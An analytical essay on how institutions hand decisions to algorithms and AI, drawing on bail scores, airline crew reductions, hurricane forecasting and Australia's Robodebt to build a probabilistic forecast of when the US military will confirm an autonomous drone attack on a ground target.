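After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether to demand money as bail. Kentucky gives its judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. A 2011 state law required judges to consider the score and presume that people with low or moderate scores should go home without paying. Judges could still decide otherwise if they gave a reason.

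The law professor Megan Stevenson used records of more than one million cases to compare decisions before and after the law. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have gone free without money bail at the first decision, but only 29% did. The law clearly changed the type of bail that judges set, but it increased releases only slightly. Missed court dates and new offences also rose.

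Judges then drifted back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody supervised how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them. Stevenson's design is weakened by other changes to criminal justice in the same law, which could have affected who came before a judge. Even so, the gap between the recommendations and the decisions was large enough to make the study good evidence that a written rule need not produce lasting delegation.

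Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the predictions did not, and found that the recommendations had their own effect on judges. A likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation to release can point to the official advice if the defendant then attacks someone.

A judge who releases a dangerous person may soon face angry voters, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well at home. This makes caution safer for the judge than accuracy. It also makes it hard to prove that a formula would have done better, because nobody can observe how the people judges detain would have behaved if released.

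Judges elsewhere have used risk scores without handing over their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that scores lengthened sentences for high-risk felony defendants and shortened them for low-risk ones. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and concluded that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. Officers may do the same, citing a targeting program's advice when it supports a choice they have already made and ignoring it otherwise. If so, their agreement with the program will not always mean that they handed it the decision.

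Other objections to scores are legal. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025), a participant with legal experience said that a defence lawyer can question an expert witness but not a score. That is a sound reason for resistance, and a more accurate program would not remove it.

### How airlines removed the flight engineer

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and other systems while two pilots flew. From 1948, American rules required one on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and certified the DC-9 jet for a flight crew of two.

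Unions then kept a third crew member in many cockpits. Pilots had already won a dispute with flight engineers over who should fill that position, so they were defending their own jobs. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but in 1970 arbitrators ordered United Airlines to fly it with three for the length of the next union contract. United kept the third crew member until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Other airlines switched to two sooner. Frontier's pilots accepted a crew of two in 1976, and Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977 and settled for two in 1979.

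The dispute became national after the FAA certified a larger DC-9 to be flown by two people in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that a deal to set up a presidential task force averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981. The task force had 120 days to answer. Its members held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and examined accident records.

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf concluded unanimously in the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) that a third crew member on the new jets "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Aircraft with two-person crews had made 42% of scheduled airline departures in 1980, and US airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million flights that year. The task force did not claim that smaller crews had caused the improvement in safety, and it complained that the accident data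 were scattered and incomplete. But jets with two-person crews had been carrying passengers for some fifteen years, so opponents could no longer call them untried.

McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots' opinions followed their experience. Those who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were enough, while those who flew in pairs tended to think two were just as safe. This impression came from conversations, not a survey. Surveys of officers mostly measure their distrust of AI before they have used it. If officers' opinions also follow their experience, much of that distrust could fade within a few years of regular use.

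Sixteen years passed between the first certification and the task force's report, even though the technology worked from the start. The unions could delay the change through contracts and strikes, but not indefinitely once regulators and airlines favoured it and the safety record supported it. This was also an easier case than most, because the pilots who gave up the third seat kept command of the aircraft.

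### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the idea for the European regulator, EASA, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They expected each solo period to last two to two and a half hours.

The main difficulty is that a second pilot catches mistakes. In one simulator test, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back. A pilot can also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. In an earlier simulation, when the pilot at the controls collapsed, a colleague in the next seat noticed after about 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no sensors that could detect a collapse as reliably.

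The researchers also found little economic reason to hurry. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and the researchers did not expect savings unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the regulator's conclusion that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, which is weaker than a finding that one pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not tell how much those systems would help.

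The American pilots' union, ALPA, says its campaign stalled a plan to fly an airliner with a reduced crew by 2026 (*RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck*, 2025). The safety findings would probably have stalled it anyway. The campaign is still growing. In December 2026 a federation of transport unions brought in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and engineers, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

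Regulators can also withdraw pilots' permission to fly alone. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed single-pilot flights in some small business jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Those jets are old designs with little automation, so the decision has no direct bearing on future airliners. But it shows that forecasts should allow for the possibility that delegation or crew reductions will be reversed.

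### Hurricane forecasters and a better model

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center adopted AI far faster than judges or pilots. They began using it in June 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that they used Google DeepMind's model in their official forecasts that year, although new models usually take years to refine. People still write and issue each forecast, and the AI only makes recommendations.

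Through early September 2026, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts from the people it advised at the center. It was more accurate in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports these results, using figures supplied by a former branch chief at the center. The model roughly matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

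Forecasters did not fully follow DeepMind's model during Hurricane Isaias. In early October conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast east but kept it west of DeepMind's average track, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later the hurricane came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

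With hindsight, the forecasters should have moved their forecast further, but they had reasons to be careful. A forecast that swings back and forth confuses the officials who order evacuations, and Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that AI models differ a good deal in skill. A single storm is also weak evidence of a model's reliability, and results over whole seasons are better. If the official forecasts are consistently less accurate than the model's, the forecasters' adjustments are making them worse on average, which is the problem Meehl described.

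The forecasters had little to fear from the model. They had worked with computer models for decades, nobody proposed eliminating their jobs, and American law largely protects the government from lawsuits over mistaken forecasts. They also learn within days whether they were right, whereas a judge can go a whole career without that kind of feedback.

### Automated debts in Australia

In Australia, a machine took over a judgment from welfare officials almost at once. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, pays many benefits every two weeks. When tax records suggested that someone had earned more than they had reported, an official used to investigate, often by asking the employer for pay records. In 2016 a program that became known as Robodebt took over most of this work, using simple arithmetic and no AI.

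The program divided a person's yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight, unless they could prove otherwise. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. The program would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported no income, and could demand money back. The agency's interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

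Errors soon came to light, but the scheme continued. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that average income could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, but it kept using the method. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful.

By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It repaid the money and settled a class action. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

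Robodebt moved fast because ministers expected large savings and the officials had little power to object. Their union criticised the scheme, but welfare officials do not control entry to their work or set its standards as doctors do. The people harmed by the errors were mostly poor, and each had to prove their innocence individually. An institution can therefore delegate a decision within months when the people who benefit from speed are not the ones harmed by mistakes.

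### The professions compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, and several would differ in another country.

| Case | Who answers for errors | How soon errors show | Who pays or saves | Strength of the profession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Mainly the doctor who signs | Weeks to years | Insurers pay for a doctor's reading | Strong | AI informs or recommends, with a few narrow exceptions |
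| Bail in Kentucky | The judge, through public criticism | Soon after a bad release; almost never after needless detention | The public pays for jails | Strong | The score recommends, and judges often depart from it |
| Airline crews | Airlines, manufacturers and captains | At once in an accident, but accidents are rare | Airlines expect to save wages | Strong, and able to strike | Third seat lost after 16 years; second seat kept |
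| Hurricane forecasts | The government, with little legal risk | Within days | The government | Expert staff with no posts under threat | AI recommends within one season |
| Robodebt | The government, after years of appeals | Months to years | The government expected to save | Weak | The program acted almost at once, then lost its role in about three years |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, but some comparisons are informative. Judges and hurricane forecasters are both public employees with little fear of lawsuits, yet forecasters quickly adopted a better tool while judges returned to their habits. The most likely explanation is that forecasters get prompt, public feedback, although they also don't have to face defendants or win elections.

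How strongly a profession is organised better explains how long delegation is delayed than whether it happens. Airline unions kept the third cockpit seat for years after regulators thought it unnecessary, but eventually lost it. The welfare officials could not delay Robodebt at all. The prospect of savings pushed airlines and the Australian government towards delegation, while Medicare's payment rules keep hospitals from delegating.

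Liability seems to matter most at the upper two levels of delegation. Radiologists, judges and weather forecasters could take a machine's advice without anyone settling who would be liable for decisions it made alone. That question had to be settled before IDx-DR and Doctronic could work alone. Yu and Talwalkar list the consequences for the decision-maker, including liability, among four influences on whether people use AI. Their evidence comes from only 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, including two with people from law. It supports including liability in a forecast but not giving it a particular weight.

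The civilian record broadly fits the military one. Where a profession is strong, machines first inform or recommend, and they act alone only in narrow tasks. Whether rules or practice change first varies more. Hurricane forecasters simply started using a better model, as staff at the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven. In Kentucky and in the airlines, new rules came first, and practice changed slowly or reverted. Anyone forecasting military use of AI who sees a new rule should therefore ask who will check that officers follow it.

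### What armed forces share in peace and in war

In peacetime a military is most like the courts. Senior officers control entry and promotion, and they rarely get a clear test of whether a computer program would have decided better. The public pays for their decisions, so no commander gains personally from making them cheaper. American service members may not form unions or strike, but their branches can delay a change through budgets, doctrine and supporters in Congress. A defense minister has more power to override the branches than airline managers had to override pilots.

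In war, errors show up sooner, but only in some tasks. A crew defending a ship knows within minutes whether its missiles stopped an attack. Hurricane forecasters also learn soon whether they were right, and this kind of feedback should help good systems earn trust quickly. Waiting also becomes more dangerous in war, because the crew may die if a person reacts too slowly.

Targeting on land is closer to Robodebt. A strike on the wrong house harms people who have no vote in the attacking country and usually no way to appeal to its army. Commanders remain legally responsible, but the force that made the strike often investigates it. If the error comes to light months later, thousands of other strikes may have relied on the same faulty data. War could therefore lead militaries to hand targeting to AI sooner, even when the system is poor, because the attacker gains from faster targeting and others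 suffer most of the mistakes.

Armed forces could improve feedback by scoring officers and programs on the same cases, as the National Hurricane Center does with its forecasts and models. But they have less reason than the center to publish the scores, because an enemy who read them would learn which targets the programs tend to miss.

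## How to turn theories and cases into a forecast

The histories of carriers, tanks, drones and civilian professions suggest how long institutions take to give up a judgment, but a forecast also needs a number and a date. A forecaster can get there in five steps:

1. Choose an event that a third party could score.
2. Pick a set of similar past cases.
3. Measure how long those cases took.
4. Adjust the result for present conditions.
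5. State a probability for each date of interest.

The example below applies these steps to American drones that attack ground targets.

### Choosing the event

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* is a useful model for the wording. It adopts the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, covers one year at a time, and counts only a statement by someone with authority to speak on the matter. The need for a statement makes the question easy to score, but it also means that a secret strike would count as a no. The example borrows this requirement:

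> Will the Pentagon confirm by 31 December 2036 that a US drone in combat attacked a ground target that no operator had approved? The attack counts only if it happened after 1 January 2027 and an operator could still have stopped it. Approving an area or a formation does not count as approving a target.

This is the third level of delegation, which Phalanx and similar defences have already reached, but only against targets in the air.

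### Picking the reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate. The table lists the dates from the carrier, tank and drone cases and scores each theory on whether it would have helped someone predict the result. A plus sign means the theory would have helped, a tilde means it would have partly helped, a minus sign means it would have misled, and a question mark means the evidence is thin or disputed.

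| Case | Workable technology | Career path | New doctrine | Transfer of authority | Civilian pressure | Promotion path | Rivalry | Culture | From below | Adoption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British carriers | 1918 | None before the war | Not before the war | Not before the war | ~ | + | − | + | ? | ~ |
| American carriers | 1922 | 1925–26 | 1943 | Early 1944 | ~ | + | + | + | ~ | + |
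| Japanese carriers | 1922 | 1927, few senior posts | 1942 | 1941, in practice | − | ~ | − | − | ? | ~ |
| British tanks | 1916 | 1923, few senior posts | From 1935, incomplete | Incomplete in 1942 | ~ | − | − | ~ | ? | ~ |
| French tanks | 1917 | About 1935 | Not before defeat in 1940 | Not before defeat in 1940 | − | + | ? | ? | ? | ~ |
| German tanks | 1918 | 1935 | 1935–40 | 1940–41 | ~ | ~ | ? | + | ? | + |
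| American tanks | 1918 | 1933–40 | 1940–41 | 1940–42 | ~ | ~ | ~ | − | ? | ~ |
| British air defence | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | By 1940 | + | ~ | − | − | ? | + |
| American drones, Vietnam era | 1962 | None | None | None | ~ | + | ? | ? | ? | + |
| Predator and Reaper | 1994 | About 2016 | After 2001 | None | + | − | + | ~ | ? | + |
| Small Ukrainian drones | 2022 | 2024 | By 2024 | Not required | ~ | − | ? | ? | + | + |

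Adoption capacity does best, helping in six cases and misleading in none. That record is not fully reliable, because it is much easier to judge how much reorganisation a method required after seeing who managed it. The promotion theory helps in four cases and misleads in three. Rivalry misleads more often than it helps. Eleven cases are too few to turn these scores into exact weights, but the scores are a reason not to base a forecast on one theory.

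### Reading off the delays

For each of the eight carrier, tank and air defence cases, a forecaster can count the years from the first workable technology until authority moved from one group of officers to another or, if it never did, until the record in the table ends. British carriers contribute 21 years, from 1918 to 1939, and American carriers 22, from 1922 to 1944. The total is 160 years, and authority moved in five of the cases, which gives a rate of about 3% a year (5 divided by 160).

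This figure is a hazard rate, like the one in the Bass model: the yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet. If the rate *h* stays constant, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

The formula calculates the chance of getting through every year without the event and subtracts it from one. At 3% a year, the chance within ten years is about 26%.

The average combines wartime and peacetime rates, which differed greatly. Of the 160 years, 146 came before 1939, and authority moved in none of them. All five transfers came in the remaining 14 years, a rate of about 36% a year. The split depends somewhat on definitions, since aviators commanded single American carriers from the mid-1920s and British ground controllers may have gained their authority just before the war. Counting both as peacetime transfers still gives a peacetime rate of about 1.5% a year.

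### Adjusting for present conditions

Several conditions in late 2026 favour a rate above 3%. The Pentagon has asked for about $54 billion for autonomous systems. A presidential memorandum requires officials to reconsider the directive on autonomous weapons every year, which CSIS calls a fixed revision cycle. Defense One (2026) reported remarks from the Pentagon that "we have to really normalize this and become early adopters". An army can also change a drone's software without building new divisions or training a generation of pilots.

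Other conditions favour a lower rate. Nobody has settled who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, and a Senate committee has approved tighter controls. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American military is unlikely to achieve an AI transformation soon, especially in physical autonomous systems.

No formula turns these conditions into percentage points. The rest of the example uses 5% a year, which gives the conditions that favour delegation somewhat more weight than those against it. A civilian case supports a similar figure, since airlines took 16 years to settle that two pilots could fly large jets without a flight engineer, and one event in 16 years is about 6% a year.

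Relying on a single theory would give a very different answer. If half of all cases take 24 years or less, as Rosen's carrier example might suggest, the chance of a transfer of authority within ten years is about 25%. If half take five years or less, as with the Polaris missile, it is 75%. But the Polaris figure measures the time to a working weapon rather than to a transfer of authority.

### Stating a probability by date

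If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through ten years without it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The chance that it happens at least once in that time is therefore about 40%.

Now suppose that a large war, meaning one in which the enemy kills many American troops and regularly jams their drones, raises the rate to 15% in three of the ten years. The chance of getting through all ten without the event is 0.95⁷ × 0.85³, or about 43%, so the chance that it happens is about 57%. The 2026 war with Iran is a reason not to count every war, because it sped up American targeting but the Pentagon has not confirmed that ground attack moved to the third level.

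The timing of the war makes no difference to the ten-year figure, but it matters a great deal for earlier dates.

| Event has happened by the end of | No large war | Large war in 2027–29 | Large war in 2034–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 14% | 39% | 14% |
| 2031 | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| 2036 | 40% | 57% | 57% |

Nobody knows whether such a war will come, so the forecaster has to weight the results with and without one by their probabilities. If *w* is the chance of a three-year war, the ten-year probability is 40% × (1 − *w*) + 57% × *w*. The next table also shows the result if war raises the rate to 36%, as in the older cases.

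| Chance of a large war within ten years | War raises the rate to 15% | War raises the rate to 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 44% |
| 30% | 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 49% | 61% |
| 80% | 54% | 73% |

With the lower wartime rate, a forecaster who thinks war very likely gives a forecast only 12 percentage points higher than one who thinks it unlikely. The assumed peacetime rate matters more. Without a war, raising that rate from 2% to 10% a year raises the ten-year forecast from 18% to 65%.

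A forecaster who is unsure of the annual rate should average the probabilities that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. Someone who thinks 2% and 10% a year are equally likely should forecast about a 42% chance of the event within ten years, whereas using the average rate of 6% would give 46%. If five years pass without the event, the probability that the 2% rate is correct rises from 50% to about 60%.

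### Few cases, chosen because they succeeded

Five events in 160 years give only a rough estimate of the rate. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 7% a year, or from roughly 10% to 50% within ten years. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the cases were independent, when a single world war probably decided most of them.

Historians also tend to study methods that eventually worked. Far fewer people have written about Moffett's airships than about his carriers. If, for each of the eight cases, officers had tried another method for just as long and then dropped it, the rate would halve to about 1.6%, and the chance within ten years would fall from 27% to 15%.

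Hindsight also affects the scores, because anyone rating the promotion theory knows how the Pacific War ended. A fairer test is to ask what the method would have predicted at the time. By 1930, the seven carrier and tank cases totaled 79 years with no transfer of authority. A common rule for events that have not happened yet adds one imaginary year with the event and one without it, which gives 1 in 81, or about 1.2% a year. A forecaster using this rate in 1930 would have put the chance of a transfer by 1944 at about 16% for each case, but authority moved in four of the seven.

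The forecaster would have failed by assuming that peace would last for the next 14 years. Including a chance of war would have helped only if the forecaster had also guessed that war would raise the rate about thirtyfold. None of the cases available in 1930 would have supported that guess.

### Where the analogies strain

When militaries adopted carriers and tanks, they shifted authority from some officers to others, but delegating decisions to AI takes authority away from officers. Worries about liability could therefore make delegation slower than the older cases suggest. Delegation could also be faster, because an AI does not compete with officers for promotion.

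Software also changes much faster than ships. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz points out that an autonomous Reaper drone would look the same from the outside as a remotely piloted one. Engineers could make the switch with a software update, whereas the American navy needed years to build a carrier. Interwar delays in designing and building equipment are therefore a poor guide to how quickly militaries will adopt AI. Delays caused by promotion boards, doctrine and law are a better guide, because a software update doesn't change these.

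A military can reverse a software change just as fast, so a forecaster may want to know whether drones will be working at the third level on a given date, not just whether they ever have. Suppose that the yearly chance of moving up to that level is *u* and the yearly chance of moving back down is *d*. The probability of being at the higher level after *t* years is:

*u* / (*u* + *d*) × (1 − (1 − *u* − *d*)^*t*)

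If the yearly chance of reaching the level and the yearly chance of falling back from it (*d*) are both 5%, the chance of being at that level after ten years is 33%, compared with 40% for having reached it at least once. The American army's treatment of its Patriot missiles after 2003 and the end of Australia's automated debt scheme are reasons to think that *d* is above zero.

Ding and Dafoe raise a broader objection to comparing AI with a weapon such as the aircraft carrier. They argue that general-purpose technologies have so many military uses, often through long chains of other inventions, that people can foresee very little of their effect on war. This counts strongly against forecasts of when "AI will transform warfare", but less against a forecast of when one military will hand one judgment to AI, which is another reason to define the event narrowly.

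### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The predictions came from five sources, including a formal think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated them from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

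These figures are encouraging, but they measure whether a technology existed, not whether militaries delegated decisions to it. A prediction counted as true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use. For example, six of eight experts gave the highest score to the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, although nearly every tank still had a crew in 2020. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before fielding new equipment. The study also dropped the forecasters' caveats and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

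Dates are much harder to get right. Kott and Perconti cite research by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year. For example, an event predicted for 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of those for shorter periods. Anyone forecasting delegation should expect success rates closer to these, which is a good reason to give a range of dates with probabilities.

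In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) checked the predictions in his own earlier book. In 2000 he had expected two of 29 technologies to change radically by 2020, eight to change a great deal and 19 to change only modestly. In 2018 he left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged. Of the eight technologies he had expected to change a great deal, seven improved only modestly and robotics changed radically. Someone who had predicted modest change for every technology would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, but would have missed computers and robotics, probably the most important changes on the list.

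O'Hanlon saw no trend in engines or armour that would make light, networked vehicles survivable, so he correctly predicted that they would not replace the Abrams tank. Most Army officers in a 2002 survey expected the opposite. O'Hanlon found it hardest to predict how technologies would combine and how military organisations would respond to them. He thinks drones advanced faster than he expected partly because the wars after 2001 gave the armed forces urgent reasons to use them. So even a forecaster with a good record on technology was weakest on organisational change, which matters most for delegation.

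Official visions may be even worse forecasts. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* calls the military's blueprint from 2000 naive and shortsighted. This is only one critic's opinion, and the Pentagon published the document partly to win support for its plans.

### Horowitz's expectations after eight years

Horowitz's 2018 article is a closer test, because it applied a theory of military adoption to AI itself.

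| Expectation in 2018 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces would easily adopt software that sorts drone video | Every American regional command uses Maven | Right |
| Software that helps manage battles would need new specialties and promotion routes | Staff in existing posts use Maven to choose targets | Wrong so far for AI that recommends |
| Services would resist AI that changed which units and jobs matter most | The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan | Too early to say |
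| Commercial AI would spread faster than AI from defence research | The Pentagon relies on commercial models, and Ukraine builds drones from commercial parts | Mostly right |
| AI built for a single task would affect militaries most over two decades | Commanders use a general-purpose model in war | Wrong |

The last error is the most instructive, because Horowitz's theory of organisations held up better than the technical forecasts he had to rely on. In 2018 he cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the American military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and game out battlefield situations in the war with Iran.

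He also expected countries to feel pressure to race, whether AI spread quickly or slowly. Nobody can score that prediction, because he gave no date or probability and named no result that would count against it.

### The dispute over pace

All the rates so far come from a time when technology improved more slowly than AI is improving in 2026. Whether they still apply depends on what limits the pace of handing decisions to AI.

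Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but the drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and Narayanan argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, a forecaster should stay close to historical rates of adoption.

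Those who expect faster change can point to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

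AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that estimate a range of 1.3 to 3 times and sees no clear bottleneck ahead.

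Forecasters have often been too cautious about capability. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

The same tests also support Kapoor and colleagues in one respect. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is fairly easy to check afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank, but not whether destroying it was worth the risk to a nearby family. AI may therefore improve more slowly at the judgments that officers most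 want to keep.

Both sides could accept all these measurements and still disagree about armies, because they disagree about whether better AI shortens an organisation's delay or only starts it sooner. Suppose drones become reliable enough in 2031 and a service takes another 15 years to accept them, until 2046. If faster progress delivers the drones in 2028, the service accepts them in 2043. If competition with China also halves the delay, the service accepts them in about 2035.

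Past cases give some support to each side. American naval aircraft improved quickly in the 1930s, but the navy did not put carriers first in its doctrine until it was at war. Hurricane forecasters, who saw results within days and whose jobs were not at risk, adopted a better model within a season. Militaries deciding about ground attack in peacetime have neither quick results nor jobs that are safe from the change, so Kapoor and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about formal permission for drones to attack unless stopped.

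Rising capability will probably speed up actual delegation, because officers have less reason to check a program that makes fewer mistakes. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both camps agreed that AI would remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029. Within months, American commanders were using it to plan strikes. A forecast of when AI will be good enough for a task is therefore a poor guide to when people will use it.

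### Live forecasting questions

Public forecasts on military autonomy are a useful check, although few people make them. On the forecasting website Metaculus (2025), 17 people forecast when any G-20 country would first field lethal weapons that AI controls with no person involved. Their median answer was May 2031, with a 25% chance of a date before late April 2029 and a 25% chance of one after July 2037. These dates imply a rate of roughly 8–12% a year, about twice the 5% in the example.

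Much of the difference may come from the question, which covers every country in the G-20 rather than just the United States. Russia is a member, and a scorer who accepted Ukrainian intelligence's account of the V2U drone might say the event had already happened. The word "field" also requires less than confirmed use in combat.

Forecasts fall sharply when a question requires an official statement. In October 2021, the final crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative question about an acknowledged autonomous strike was 0% for the following year. That was a sensible forecast of the Pentagon's public statements, but it gave almost no information about the capabilities of its drones.

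Forecasters also expect little help from treaties. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), 48 forecasters put the chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 at 5%. Earlier forecasters were too hopeful about companies. In *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to* (Anthony, 2018), they expected about six of the ten to promise not to develop such weapons, and two did.

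Forecasters can test themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Because a single result is mostly luck, forecasters could also answer thirty narrower questions with deadlines in the next one to three years, such as whether a revised directive will drop a particular approval requirement. This would test their judgment long before 2036.
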